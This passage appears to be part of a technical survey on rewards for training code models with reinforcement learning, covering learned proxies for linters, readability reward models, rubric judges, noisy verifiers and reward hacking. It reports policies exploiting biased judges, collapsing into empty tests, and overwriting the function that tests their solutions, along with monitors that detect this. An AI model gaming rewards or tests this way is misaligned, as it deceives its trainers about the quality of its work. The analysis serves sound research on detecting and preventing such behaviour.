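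Nichols and colleagues combined the measured reward with the learned one and did not compare them, so it is unclear which taught the policy more. Leaving out the synthetic problems made the trained model's code slower on parallel programs and on a set of numerical kernels, but this removed training problems along with the learned reward, so the result doesn't isolate the reward's effect. They describe real runtimes as the best annotation when they are available. For style, the equivalent measurement is nearly always available, because a linter needs only the source code.

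### A learned stand-in for a static analyser

*Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues, 2023; revised January 2025) applies this approach in full. The method is called Reinforcement Learning from Static Quality Metrics (RLSQM), and its setting is related to linting but not quite the same. The policy writes unit tests in C#, and a static analyser that the researchers built checks them for good practice and for "test smells", the testing equivalent of code smells.

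A unit test calls one method and checks the result, usually with an assertion, a statement that fails if the result is wrong. The analyser checks whether the test parses, contains an assertion, calls the method it is meant to test, and has a comment and a descriptive name. It also checks for the same assertion twice in a row, and for conditional logic or exception handling, which make a test harder to follow. A lint rule could check all of these properties.

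Steenhoek and colleagues used Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, as the policy. They collected 62,103 methods from 82 open-source projects and had Codex write 100 tests for each method. About 17% of the tests did not parse, 31% had no assertion and 37% never called the method under test.

Training then had three stages, each using a different third of the methods, and no project appeared in more than one stage. In the first, Codex learned to imitate the tests it had written that passed the analyser's main checks. In the second, a copy of that fine-tuned model was trained on 10,000 pairs of prompt and test to predict the analyser's score, with squared error as the loss. In the third, PPO trained the policy on 1,000 prompts, and the reward was the predicted score minus a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02.

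The analyser's score for a single property *k* is

$$R_k = \begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the test does not parse}\\ 0 & \text{if it parses but lacks the property}\\ 1 & \text{if it parses and has the property}\end{cases}$$

For a smell, the desired property is its absence. To reward several properties together, the researchers added their scores and still gave −1 to any test that did not parse, so the combined reward for their four main properties ranges from −1 to 4.

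In the paper's equations, PPO maximises the learned model's prediction as its reward, although an overview in the paper describes the analyser as feeding reinforcement learning "directly".

### What the training changed

Training on one property at a time gave these results on methods from projects outside the training set. The last column is calculated from the published figures and relies on the analyser counting a test that does not parse as having no assertion.

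| Model | Parses | Has assertion | Calls the method | Has comment | Assertion, among tests that parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 86.6% | 73.4% | 72.9% | 19.5% | 85% |
| After imitation stage | 88.4% | 84.9% | 80.0% | 15.3% | 96% |
| Rewarded for assertions | 99.4% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 5.5% | 93% |
| Rewarded for calling the method | 98.8% | 95.2% | 90.9% | 6.6% | 96% |
| Rewarded for comments | 99.1% | 94.4% | 92.8% | 5.2% | 95% |

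Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated syntax errors. Steenhoek and colleagues attribute this to the policy's exposure to bad examples, which imitation does not provide. Codex and the imitation model often repeated assertions or comments until they ran out of room, leaving an incomplete test. The later models mostly avoided this.

The gain in assertions is less impressive when separated from the gain in syntax. Among tests that parse, the share with an assertion rose from 85% to 96% in the imitation stage, which used the analyser only as a filter and had no learned reward. Reinforcement learning left that share about the same or slightly lower. Most of the further rise in the overall share, from 84.9% to about 95%, comes from tests that now parse.

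The best results came from models rewarded for several properties. The strongest overall was rewarded for calling the method and for avoiding conditionals and exceptions. The share of its tests with assertions was about 23 percentage points higher than Codex's, and only 0.03% of its tests contained a conditional or exception handling, down from 2.56%. Up to 99.6% of tests had valid syntax. The strongest model matched or beat the much larger GPT-4 on these properties, though the two were nearly equal on calling the method and on duplicate assertions.

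Other combinations were disappointing:

| Reward | Has assertion | Calls the method | Duplicate assertion | Conditional or exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation stage | 84.9% | 80.0% | 1.49% | 0.23% |
| One property at a time (four separate models) | 92.8% | 90.9% | 1.35% | 0.16% |
| Call + no conditional | 96.5% | 90.8% | 0.55% | 0.03% |
| Call + no duplicate + no conditional | 92.9% | 92.8% | 0.85% | 0.08% |
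| Assertion + call + no conditional | 88.0% | 76.1% | 0.78% | 0.42% |
| All four | 89.8% | 84.7% | 1.19% | 0.21% |

When the reward combined two properties, six of the twelve results for those properties were better than with a separate model for each property, and six were worse. With three properties, four of nine were better. Adding assertions to the best pair of properties cut the share of tests that call the method to 76.1%, below its level before reinforcement learning, even though the model was rewarded for those calls. The researchers suspect that the policy stopped exploring once it reached a fairly high reward.

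Training on one property and then another was no more reliable. Six of twelve results were better or about level, and six were worse. A policy trained first to avoid duplicate assertions and then to include assertions ended with duplicates in 2.78% of its tests, close to Codex's starting rate.

### Failures, and where they came from

Steenhoek and colleagues report that policies tended to drift far from the original model in pursuit of reward. Some collapsed into writing a narrow range of tests, including empty ones, and some neglected every property except the rewarded one. Policies trained without the imitation stage often repeated assertions or comments. The researchers dealt with this partly by using the analyser to score every saved version of the policy on a validation set and keeping the one with the best overall quality, so they still needed the real analyser to supervise training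 on its stand-in.

They also had to balance the reward model's training labels before every round, because one label was usually much more common than the other and a model trained on the unbalanced data would be biased towards it.

The learned model did not cause all of these failures. An empty test parses, repeats no assertion and contains no conditional, so the analyser itself would give it the top score on both smells. A direct reward for avoiding smells would therefore encourage the same collapse.

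Although one policy was rewarded for writing comments, it included them in only 5.2% of its tests, down from 15.3%. Steenhoek and colleagues suggest that the imitation stage, which had already made comments rarer, gave the policy a poor starting point. They add that, without careful settings, policies kept writing comments past the length limit, which broke the syntax.

We can also calculate the reward the analyser would have given. Before reinforcement learning, the average reward for comments was 0.153 from tests that had one, minus 0.116 from tests that failed to parse, or 0.037. Afterwards it was 0.052 − 0.009, or 0.043. The true reward therefore rose slightly while two thirds of the comments disappeared. The reward model may have been entirely accurate, and the fault may lie in the scoring rule, which let the policy offset the lost comments with fewer tests that failed to parse.

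A third oddity is that the policy rewarded for calling the method under test produced more assertions than the one rewarded for assertions, 95.2% against 92.8%. In the researchers' data, 34% of calls to that method sit inside an assertion, and they infer that the reward model learned to reward the two together. This is plausible because a learned proxy has no explicit rule and can reward anything that accompanies the label. But the policy rewarded for comments also beat the assertion policy on assertions, and comments do not usually contain assertions. Fewer broken tests would explain much of the gain in both cases. Even with an exact reward, a policy that learns to write more calls may also write more of the assertions that often surround them.

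### Three reasons for learning the score

Steenhoek and colleagues concede that the analyser could have supplied the reward directly, but they give three reasons for training a model instead.

One argument for training a classifier is that the approach extends to vaguer criteria, since the same training code would work if the labels came from people judging whether a test is clear. This is true, and probably the strongest of the three arguments, but it is a reason to use a reward model for clarity, not to replace the linter on questions the linter can settle.

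Another argument for a learned model is that it can combine several metrics into one score. RLSQM, however, already combines them when it adds up the analyser's scores to make the training label. PPO could have used that sum directly as the reward.

The last argument is that a learned model can score code the linter cannot parse. In principle, it could separate a test with one missing bracket from gibberish, which would help a policy that rarely writes valid code. But every unparseable test in the training data has the same label, −1, so the better the model learns its labels, the less it distinguishes between these tests. More than 80% of Codex's tests also parsed from the beginning, so most already had a usable score.

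Exact tools are also getting better at handling incomplete code. The partial-program analyser of Shao and colleagues works on security rules, and *Generative Compilation* (2026) does something comparable for compilers. Its method "seals" an unfinished program by adding whatever is needed to complete it, then passes it to an ordinary compiler. The paper proves, for a small formal version of Rust, that its way of sealing has the guarantees the method needs. In experiments on Rust itself, the system caught many type and memory errors long before the end of the file, and fewer programs failed to compile than when feedback came only after the code was finished. The study did not include training a policy on the result, and it tested a compiler rather than a linter. Still, exact tools' need for finished code is a weak argument for a learned proxy when researchers keep finding ways round that requirement.

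### The comparison nobody ran

RLSQM needed one more experiment, with the same policy, prompts and PPO settings but the analyser's own score as the reward. Without it, the results show that a learned proxy can carry enough of the analyser's signal to train on, but not that the proxy did as well as the analyser would have, let alone better. The extra run would also have shown which of the failures above the proxy caused. If comments had also disappeared under the exact reward, for example, the scoring rule would be the cause.

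The paper reports that the reward model's squared error on validation data was close to zero. However, the imitation model generated the validation tests before PPO began to change the policy's output, and small errors can matter a great deal once training starts to exploit them.

The results also come from the same analyser that supplied the labels. This is less circular than scoring the policy with the reward model, since it shows that the policy met the analyser's criteria rather than merely exploiting errors in the reward model. It doesn't show whether the tests got better. Steenhoek and colleagues did not compile or run them, and a test can contain an assertion and call the right method without checking anything useful.

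The learned model also did not obviously save any work. The researchers ran the analyser on 10,000 tests to label the reward model's data. PPO then made three passes over 1,000 prompts. If it generated one test per prompt on each pass, only about 3,000 tests needed scoring, and running the analyser on those directly would have taken less work.

### When a proxy could still pay

That arithmetic changes with a slow checker and a long training run. Suppose the checker takes *t* seconds per program, the proxy takes *u*, training scores *R* programs, and the proxy needs *L* labelled programs and *C* seconds of training. The proxy saves time when

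$$R\,(t-u) > L\,t + C$$

A whole-program analyser that needs a minute per program would use about 1,670 hours of processor time to score 100,000 programs. Labelling 10,000 programs to train a proxy would use about 170 hours, so the proxy would save a lot of processor time even after counting its training. Jain and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Static analysis was slow enough to delay their training, so they used only standalone programs without dependencies on other packages. They asked for faster analysis, but a proxy would be another solution. For Pylint or Ruff on short programs, *t* is so small that the inequality rarely holds.

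When the checker is slow, the trainer can also compromise by scoring every program with the proxy and running the real tool on a random sample. Checking the sample takes little time and shows when the proxy and the tool start to disagree. The trainer can then add the sampled programs to the labelled data and retrain the proxy.

Some checkers can be run only a limited number of times. A company may pay for a commercial analyser by the scan, or a customer may run its own private rules on delivered code and return only a list of findings. In either case, the trainer can collect a few thousand verdicts but not one for each of the hundreds of thousands of programs that reinforcement learning produces. A classifier trained on the collected verdicts can predict the rest. The licence would have to permit this use of the verdicts, and the classifier would become outdated whenever the owner changed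 the rules.

People are the slowest checkers. A senior developer might review thirty short programs in an hour, so 10,000 labels would take about 330 hours, and reviewing every program in a training run is not feasible. For style judgments that need a human reviewer, a learned reward is the only practical option, and no exact tool exists that would be more accurate.

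## The case for rewarding readability that linters cannot check

Much of what a senior developer objects to in a review is code that already passes the linter. These two versions of the order function, each in its own file, compute the same total, and neither breaks any of Pylint's default rules:

```python
"""Module for data."""

def process(data, value):
    """Process the data."""
    # Loop over the data.
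    result = 0
    for thing in data:
        if thing["quantity"] > 0 and not thing["free"]:
            result += thing["price"] * thing["quantity"]
    return result * (1 + value)
```

```python
"""Totals for customer orders."""

def order_total(items, tax_rate):
    """Return the price of all charged items, including tax.

    `tax_rate` is a fraction, so 0.2 means 20%.
    """
    charged = [item for item in items if item["quantity"] > 0 and not item["free"]]
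    subtotal = sum(item["price"] * item["quantity"] for item in charged)
    return subtotal * (1 + tax_rate)
```

The name `value` passes Pylint's pattern check, but a reader has to work out that it means a tax rate and then guess whether to pass 0.2 or 20. The docstring "Process the data." satisfies the docstring rule, and the comment repeats the line of code below it. Moving `1 + value` into a separate, documented function called `add_one` would also pass, though the function is unnecessary. All the linter rewards described earlier give both files the maximum score, so they provide no training signal favoring the second.

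Some researchers conclude that the reward should aim at human or expert judgement and use linter findings as one input at most. Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) argue in *CodeUltraFeedback* that external tools apply inflexible standards and miss much of what a user asked for. However, programmers judge readability differently. Most would prefer the name `order_total` to `process`, but some would rather read a loop than a list comprehension, so a trainer has to decide whose preference counts.

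### Learning from pairs of programs

One method trains a reward model on pairs of programs that do the same job, with a label for the more readable one. People can usually choose between two programs more consistently than they can mark each out of ten. The standard objective, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability. With *r<sub>c</sub>* for the score of the chosen program, *r<sub>r</sub>* for the score of the rejected one, and σ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1,

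$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}, \qquad L = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

If the model gives `order_total` 1.5 and `process` 0.5, it predicts a 73% chance that a reader prefers `order_total`, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of `order_total` relative to that of `process`.

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Such a shift also has no effect in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. Combining the readability score with a test reward in a weighted sum needs more care, because the spread of the readability scores then determines how much they count.

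Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, add two terms to keep the scores under control:

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) \;-\; \lambda\,\log p(y_c) \;+\; \mu\,(r_c + r_r)^2$$

The λ term trains the reward model to go on predicting the text of the chosen program, *y<sub>c</sub>*, so that it keeps some of its general knowledge of code. The μ term holds the two scores near zero on average. (The paper prints the μ term with the opposite sign, which would push scores away from zero, so the formula here follows its stated purpose.)

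### Themis

Themis is a family of reward models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Paul and colleagues trained the models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs in eight languages. The pairs cover five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability together with maintainability. A short text prompt specifies which criterion the model should apply.

Many of the pairs come from GitHub commits. The researchers searched for commits that change a single file, used a classifier for each criterion to find the relevant ones, and had several language models discard those with mixed or unclear aims. Another model then wrote an instruction that the code could have been written to follow. They treated the version after the commit as the better one, so a readability label reflects that a developer thought the change worth making. This is closer to human judgement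 than a linter's output, but it is a weaker signal than comparisons of the two versions by several developers.

The accompanying benchmark has about 8,900 pairs, of which 1,499 test readability and maintainability. Most of those come from commits, but 128 are maintainability fixes that CodeQL confirmed, so a static analyser still supplies part of the standard. A model is correct when it scores the better program higher. These are some of the accuracies:

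| Reward model | Functional correctness | Readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32B | 94.3% | 87.6% |
| Themis, 8B | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Themis, 0.6B | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| Athene-RM, 70B, a general-purpose model | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| AceCodeRM, 32B, a code model | 73.7% | 46.4% |
| Themis, 8B, trained only on correctness pairs | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Themis, 8B, trained only on readability pairs | 76.6% | 71.1% |

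Themis scores 12 points higher on readability than Athene-RM, the best of the earlier models. AceCodeRM scores slightly below chance. The model trained only on correctness pairs scores 62.3% on readability, which suggests that learning to recognise working code teaches a model little about readable code.

A model trained only on readability pairs also did poorly, scoring 15 points below the full 8B model. Paul and colleagues take this as evidence that training on one criterion improves performance on the others. But the full model was also trained on many more pairs, which could account for some of the gain.

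Even the largest model misjudges about one readability pair in eight, compared with one in seventeen for correctness. Increasing the model's size from 8B to 32B improved readability accuracy by only 1.5 points. Disagreement among developers may limit how accurate a model can be, because some commits labelled as improvements are matters of taste.

The accuracy figure also probably includes pairs from commits that only fix lint findings, which a linter could decide exactly. Accuracy on pairs where both versions are lint-clean would better test the argument for a learned reward.

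Paul and colleagues tested Themis as a scorer but did not use it to train a policy. They had it rank 40 model-written solutions per problem and judge pairs altered to mislead it. The 32B model chose correctly in 83.0% of the altered Python pairs and the 0.6B model in 53.1%. Both tests concern correctness, so they do not show how well Themis would score code from a policy optimized to make its code look readable.

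### Grading against a written rubric

The second method needs no preference pairs. A trainer writes down the criteria and has a language model grade each program against them. In the form that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, the judge answers yes or no to each of *K* criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of yes answers:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

A rubric for the order function might score whether the names make clear what the values are (weight 3), whether the docstring adds information beyond the function's signature (2), and whether every helper function is needed (1). A competent judge would give `order_total` a score of 1 and `process` a score of 1/6, because `process` meets only the last criterion. The standard can be changed by adding a sentence to the rubric, whereas a preference model would need new preference pairs.

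Rubric scores are coarse, so programs of similar quality often tie. In Paul and colleagues' benchmark, the 14B version of R3, a reward model that writes its score as text, got 25.0% of the readability pairs right. That is far below chance, presumably because the model often gave both programs the same score. Paul and colleagues attribute weak results of this kind to the low resolution of written scores.

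Weyssow and colleagues used a rubric to produce the preference data in CodeUltraFeedback, an earlier dataset. They divided 10,000 programming instructions equally among five preferences, including readability and coding style. Four models from a pool of 14 answered each instruction. GPT-3.5-Turbo then graded all four answers together on a scale of 1 to 5 and gave a reason for each grade.

Readability grades depend heavily on the rubric's wording. This rubric covers clarity, conciseness, relevance and comprehensibility, but three of its four questions are about comments and documentation, and none mentions names. The judge gave CodeLlama's answer for one search algorithm 2 out of 5, writing, "The code is clear, but the comments are minimal". A policy trained on these grades would learn to write more comments, even for code that needs none.

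Weyssow and colleagues used the graded answers to train CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, first by imitation and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss without a separate reward model. It takes the policy's own probabilities as the score,

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where π is the probability of answer *y* under the policy and π<sub>ref</sub> its probability under the reference model. Training therefore makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

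With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the tuned 7B model beat every larger open model in the comparison, including WizardCoder-33B. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also labelled the training data, so the result partly measures how well the model learned its preferences. Under GPT-4-Turbo the gains were smaller, though the model still beat the 13B and 34B versions of CodeLlama. It also solved more problems on HumanEval, so learning these preferences did not make its code less likely to work. The second judge makes the result more credible, but both judges come from the same company and may favour code that programmers would not.

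### When a policy finds the judge's weakness

A language model's preferences are harder to list than a linter's blind spots, which are fixed and which anyone can find by reading its rules. Reinforcement learning may find those preferences before people do. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately biasing a judge. Their tasks were following instructions and answering health questions, so the evidence on code is indirect.

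One judge scored each answer normally. A second looked for a chosen feature, and any answer that had it earned a bonus:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

The feature was specific words, a specific layout, a phrase of blessing, or self-praise in the answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the biased score and tracked the clean score separately. They defined hacking as starting when both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

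Policies exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The association column below shows an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means successful answers had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Association with success | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
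| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, policies found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to accompany good answers. They then exploited it quickly unless the feature was hard to produce. When prompted directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%, and only the layout spread slowly.

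Code comments probably pose both dangers. They often accompany careful work, and a model can easily add them to any program. If a readability judge overrates comments, as the CodeUltraFeedback rubric seems to encourage, a policy will probably learn to exploit this early in training.

In some runs, training left the model worse than before. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Training on the clean judge raised the score to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On the health benchmark, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. The bonus for particular words did less harm there, leaving the model at 44.4, still above its starting score.

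These experiments show how a small policy responds to a bias of known size, but they do not measure how biased an ordinary readability judge is. A bonus of 0.5 for a single phrase may be larger than most natural preferences. The clean score also comes from a language model, so it has its own biases.

### Replies to the objection

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that using a stronger judge is not enough to prevent reward hacking when the rubric omits important faults. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they followed the rubric but preferred the original model without it. The gains were concentrated in criteria that test whether something is present. "Does the function have a docstring?" is one such criterion, and a linter can already check it. "Does the docstring add anything to the signature?" leaves less room for padding but is harder to judge.

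Another reply is to watch for reward hacking and stop training when it appears. *Rubric Dropout* regrades the policy's answers every 20 steps with a stronger judge from a different model family, and tracks how far the training judge overrates them. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads only the training logs and compares early answers with late ones. It detected hacking in all six affected runs. Its estimate of when the hacking began was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, the slow-spreading layout run. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, each missed three of the six. The agent doesn't repair the reward, but a trainer can use its estimate to decide roughly which saved version of the policy to go back to.

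A trainer could use the linter to check the rules it covers and use the judge only for the remaining questions, which would give the policy fewer opportunities to exploit the judge. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the company's latest models, describes the same division for tasks in professional software. Code checks facts such as database values and file formats, and a language model grades the open-ended content.

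A correctness gate limits the damage a policy can do by hacking a style reward, though the policy could still fill working programs with useless comments. Masud and colleagues advise trainers to reserve preference rewards for secondary goals and to put them behind such a gate where possible.

### How one developer rewards style

Xiaomi researchers have published the details of such a gate in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They start by observing that GRPO with a pass/fail test reward treats all passing programs alike. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which reports on practical experience of training coding agents, describes the same problem with fixes of different quality.

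Their method has a language model examine all the attempts at one task together. The model can open files and run checks, and it has to cite evidence for any criticism. It scores each passing attempt from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

$$0.30\,s_{\text{approach}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{precision}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{minimality}} + 0.15\,s_{\text{side effects}} + 0.10\,s_{\text{style}}$$

The style criterion covers consistency with the surrounding code, including its conventions and comments. It has the smallest weight, although minimality also takes in readability faults such as redundant helper functions. The ranking gives each passing attempt *i* a factor *f<sub>i</sub>* between 0.2 and 1. With *p* for the share of attempts that pass and *f̄* for the average factor among them, the advantage of a passing attempt becomes

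$$A_i = (1-p)\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

Suppose three of six attempts pass, with factors of 1, 0.85 and 0.4. Without the ranking, each passing attempt would have an advantage of +0.5. With it, they get about +0.67, +0.57 and +0.27, and the failures stay at −0.5. The total is unchanged, and even the untidiest passing program ranks above every failing one. The mixed reward that probably hurt OLMo's correctness did not guarantee this order.

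The advantages are still zero when every attempt passes, so the policy learns nothing about style or other aspects of quality from the tasks it always solves, even though quality is all it can still improve on those tasks.

Dong and colleagues compared this method with a pass/fail reward on MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Claude Opus 5, which had not graded the training runs, reviewed attempts at 30 software tasks without being told which method produced them. Attempts from the new method received an average quality score of 4.03, against 3.70 for those from the pass/fail reward. Passing attempts from the new method had an average win rate of 69.8%.

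By that point, the baseline's pass rate on the full benchmark had already fallen from 58.5% to 50.2% in eight steps. The quality score also covers failed attempts, so the win rate among passing attempts is the fairer figure. The clearest improvements were in precision, minimality and avoiding side effects, so the study provides little evidence about style in the narrow sense. No programmers took part in the review, whereas Robeyns and Aitchison had people compare the programs.

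Other researchers leave style out on purpose. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a system that predicts an agent's final reward from its unfinished work, and the instructions for writing its rubrics forbid separate criteria for formatting, comments or cleanup. That suits the system's purpose, since harmless formatting differences would only add noise to its predictions.

Grading time and cost are other reasons to hesitate. Dong and colleagues needed about 2,000 seconds to grade each group of 16 attempts with Claude Opus 5, and 600 with a model trained for the purpose. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on the reinforcement learning stage of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's training, including about $330,000 (12.7%) on grading across all kinds of task.

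## How well a learned proxy tracks the linter during training

The error rate of a linter's learned proxy is easy to measure, unlike that of a readability grader, because the linter gives the right answer for each program. It can be measured by running the proxy and the linter on the same programs and counting the disagreements. The count alone does not predict what happens when a policy trains on the proxy, because that also depends on which programs they disagree about and how often the policy writes them.

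A proxy can give a wrong pass, when it passes a program that has findings, or a false alarm, when it flags a compliant one. (Papers on reward checkers call the first a false positive, while people who use linters usually mean the second by that term.)

### Random errors

Let *r* be the linter's verdict, 1 for a compliant program and 0 for any other. Suppose the proxy passes a non-compliant program with probability *a* and fails a compliant one with probability *b*, whatever else the program contains. Its average reward is then

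$$E[\tilde r \mid r] = a(1-r) + (1-b)\,r = a + (1-a-b)\,r$$

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, compliant programs receive an average reward of 0.8 and non-compliant ones 0.1. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, so the policy still learns to comply, but more slowly. If *a* + *b* equals 1, both kinds of program receive the same average reward, and above 1 the non-compliant ones receive more. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this relation for pass/fail checkers in general. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant *a* and leaves the factor *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

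*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how *J* affects GRPO in a simplified model where every solution is either good or bad. When *J* is positive, the share of bad solutions shrinks towards zero, and noise only slows this. When *J* is zero the policy drifts, and when it is negative the bad solutions take over. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with randomly flipped rewards, and the direction changed at *J* = 0, as the simplified model predicts.

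*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, reports results from that experiment at *J* = 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when false alarms dominated, 14.6 when wrong passes dominated, and 20.8 with correct rewards. Real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning usually means a worse model, even though the noisy runs would in theory catch up eventually.

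*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports more optimistic results, also for code. Flipping the verdicts of whole groups up to 15% of the time lowered the best validation reward by less than two points. Gupta and Joshi found that flipping 10% of individual programs' verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Flipping individual verdicts is closer to what a proxy does, since a proxy can misjudge one program in a group and not the next.

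Those experiments redrew the noise each time the policy returned to a prompt, and the paper states that its controlled tests do not model persistent blind spots. A frozen proxy gives the same program the same score every time, so all its errors are persistent.

### Errors tied to features of the code

A proxy trained on public repositories may learn that files with type hints tend to pass the linter, because careful programmers both add type hints and follow the linter's rules. It would then score any file with type hints too high. This error recurs on every prompt, so averaging over more programs doesn't remove it, and a policy that starts adding type hints gets a higher reward whether or not its code is compliant. Similarly, a proxy that wrongly flags nested functions would train the policy to avoid them.

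*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests such errors by building faults into a checker for simple reasoning tasks. One faulty checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the policy's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Another accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", and the success rate stalled at 64.3%. When the "python" fault worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it and training was close to normal, because a wrong answer rewarded half the time earns less on average than the right answer, which the policy could usually find. A policy can also learn to avoid false rejections. One began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

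Errors like these can harm the policy even when *J* is well above zero. Cai and colleagues trained a small maths model with a reward that passed 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the answer's format. *J* was therefore 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for others. The same answer always received the same verdict. Training lowered the model's average score on six benchmarks from 20.3 to 17.6.

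The best counterexample is a code-generation study, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which examined naturally occurring reward errors. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs always pass them. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks with either the original tests or a much larger set, using five random seeds for each. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions finished only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks.

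Under written rules, 47.6% of the wrongly rewarded programs had genuine bugs, and many of the rest were artefacts of the larger test set. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow after the first steps, and the model made the same mistakes before training. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach the policy to exploit the tests, at least for small models over 400 steps.

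This is somewhat reassuring for anyone using a learned proxy. However, a gap in the tests for one exercise only rewards a particular wrong answer to that exercise, while a proxy's mistake about type hints or nested functions applies to every prompt, so the policy can learn it as a general habit.

### Rare breaches and false alarms

A proxy with fixed error rates also becomes less useful as the policy improves. A proxy that catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of clean programs has a *J* of 0.9. If 100 programs in 1,000 breach a rule, it flags 95 of those and 45 of the 900 clean ones, so about two thirds of its flags are right. Once training has reduced breaches to one in 1,000, it probably flags that one program along with about 50 clean ones.

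| Programs that breach the rule | Flags that are right | Variation in reward explained by real breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 61% |
| 2.3% | 31% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2% |

With *p* for the share of programs that breach the rule and *q* for the share the proxy passes, the last column is

$$\frac{J^2\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

By the bottom row, nearly all the differences in reward between programs are proxy error.

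GRPO makes this worse by rescaling rewards within each group. In groups of eight, with one program in 1,000 in breach, the linter's rewards would differ within fewer than one group in a hundred, and updates on style would almost stop. The proxy flags at least one program in 34% of groups. When it flags exactly one, that program is almost always clean, but it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, the same as if the breach were real.

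If the false alarms are random, these updates mostly cancel out. If the false alarms are tied to a feature, the updates all push the policy the same way, and too few real breaches remain to outweigh them. This is one cause of overoptimisation, where the proxy's score rises while real quality falls.

In the model of Rad and colleagues, random false alarms slow the last stage of training. With correct rewards, the share of bad solutions eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is training time, so cutting it to a tenth takes about three times as long. With any fixed rate of false alarms, it falls in proportion to 1/*t*, and the same cut takes ten times as long. Wrong passes alone do not change the 1/*t*² pattern, and they do more damage earlier, when the policy still writes plenty of bad code for the proxy to pass.

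### What false alarms cost in working code

A false alarm penalises everything in a program, including the parts that make it work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* offers related evidence from a coding environment where Qwen3-4B can raise its reward by overwriting the function that tests its solutions. The researchers added monitors to flag this behaviour, and either penalised flagged programs or left them out of the training update.

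With a perfect monitor, both methods largely eliminated the cheating without loss of coding ability. The researchers then flipped some of its verdicts to simulate monitors that are 90% or 70% accurate. Penalties reduced coding performance more when the monitor was less accurate, probably because the policy learned to avoid harmless parts of honest solutions. At the same accuracy, leaving out flagged programs harmed coding performance less but allowed more cheating.

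Accuracy was also a poor predictor of how much the model cheated. Cheating stayed at zero with a small classifier that read the model's internal activations and was about 80% accurate during training, but averaged 15% with the simulated 90%-accurate monitor. Each setting had three runs, and results varied widely between them, so the ranking is provisional. But it fits the evidence from faulty checkers that the kind of error matters at least as much as the error rate.

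These monitors checked for cheating, which is rarer and more harmful than an unused import. A style proxy would normally have a smaller weight in the reward, so each false alarm would lower the reward by less. But it would score every program in every group, and by the end of training nearly all the programs it penalized would be clean.

### A learned reward that beat the tests it imitates

The strongest argument on the other side is Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a program passes its tests, then used it in GRPO without running any code. The resulting policies were better than those trained on the tests themselves. These are average success rates over four coding benchmarks, for two sizes of Qwen3 trained on the same 24,000 problems:

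| Reward used in training | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Tests, pass or fail | 37.01 | 39.12 |
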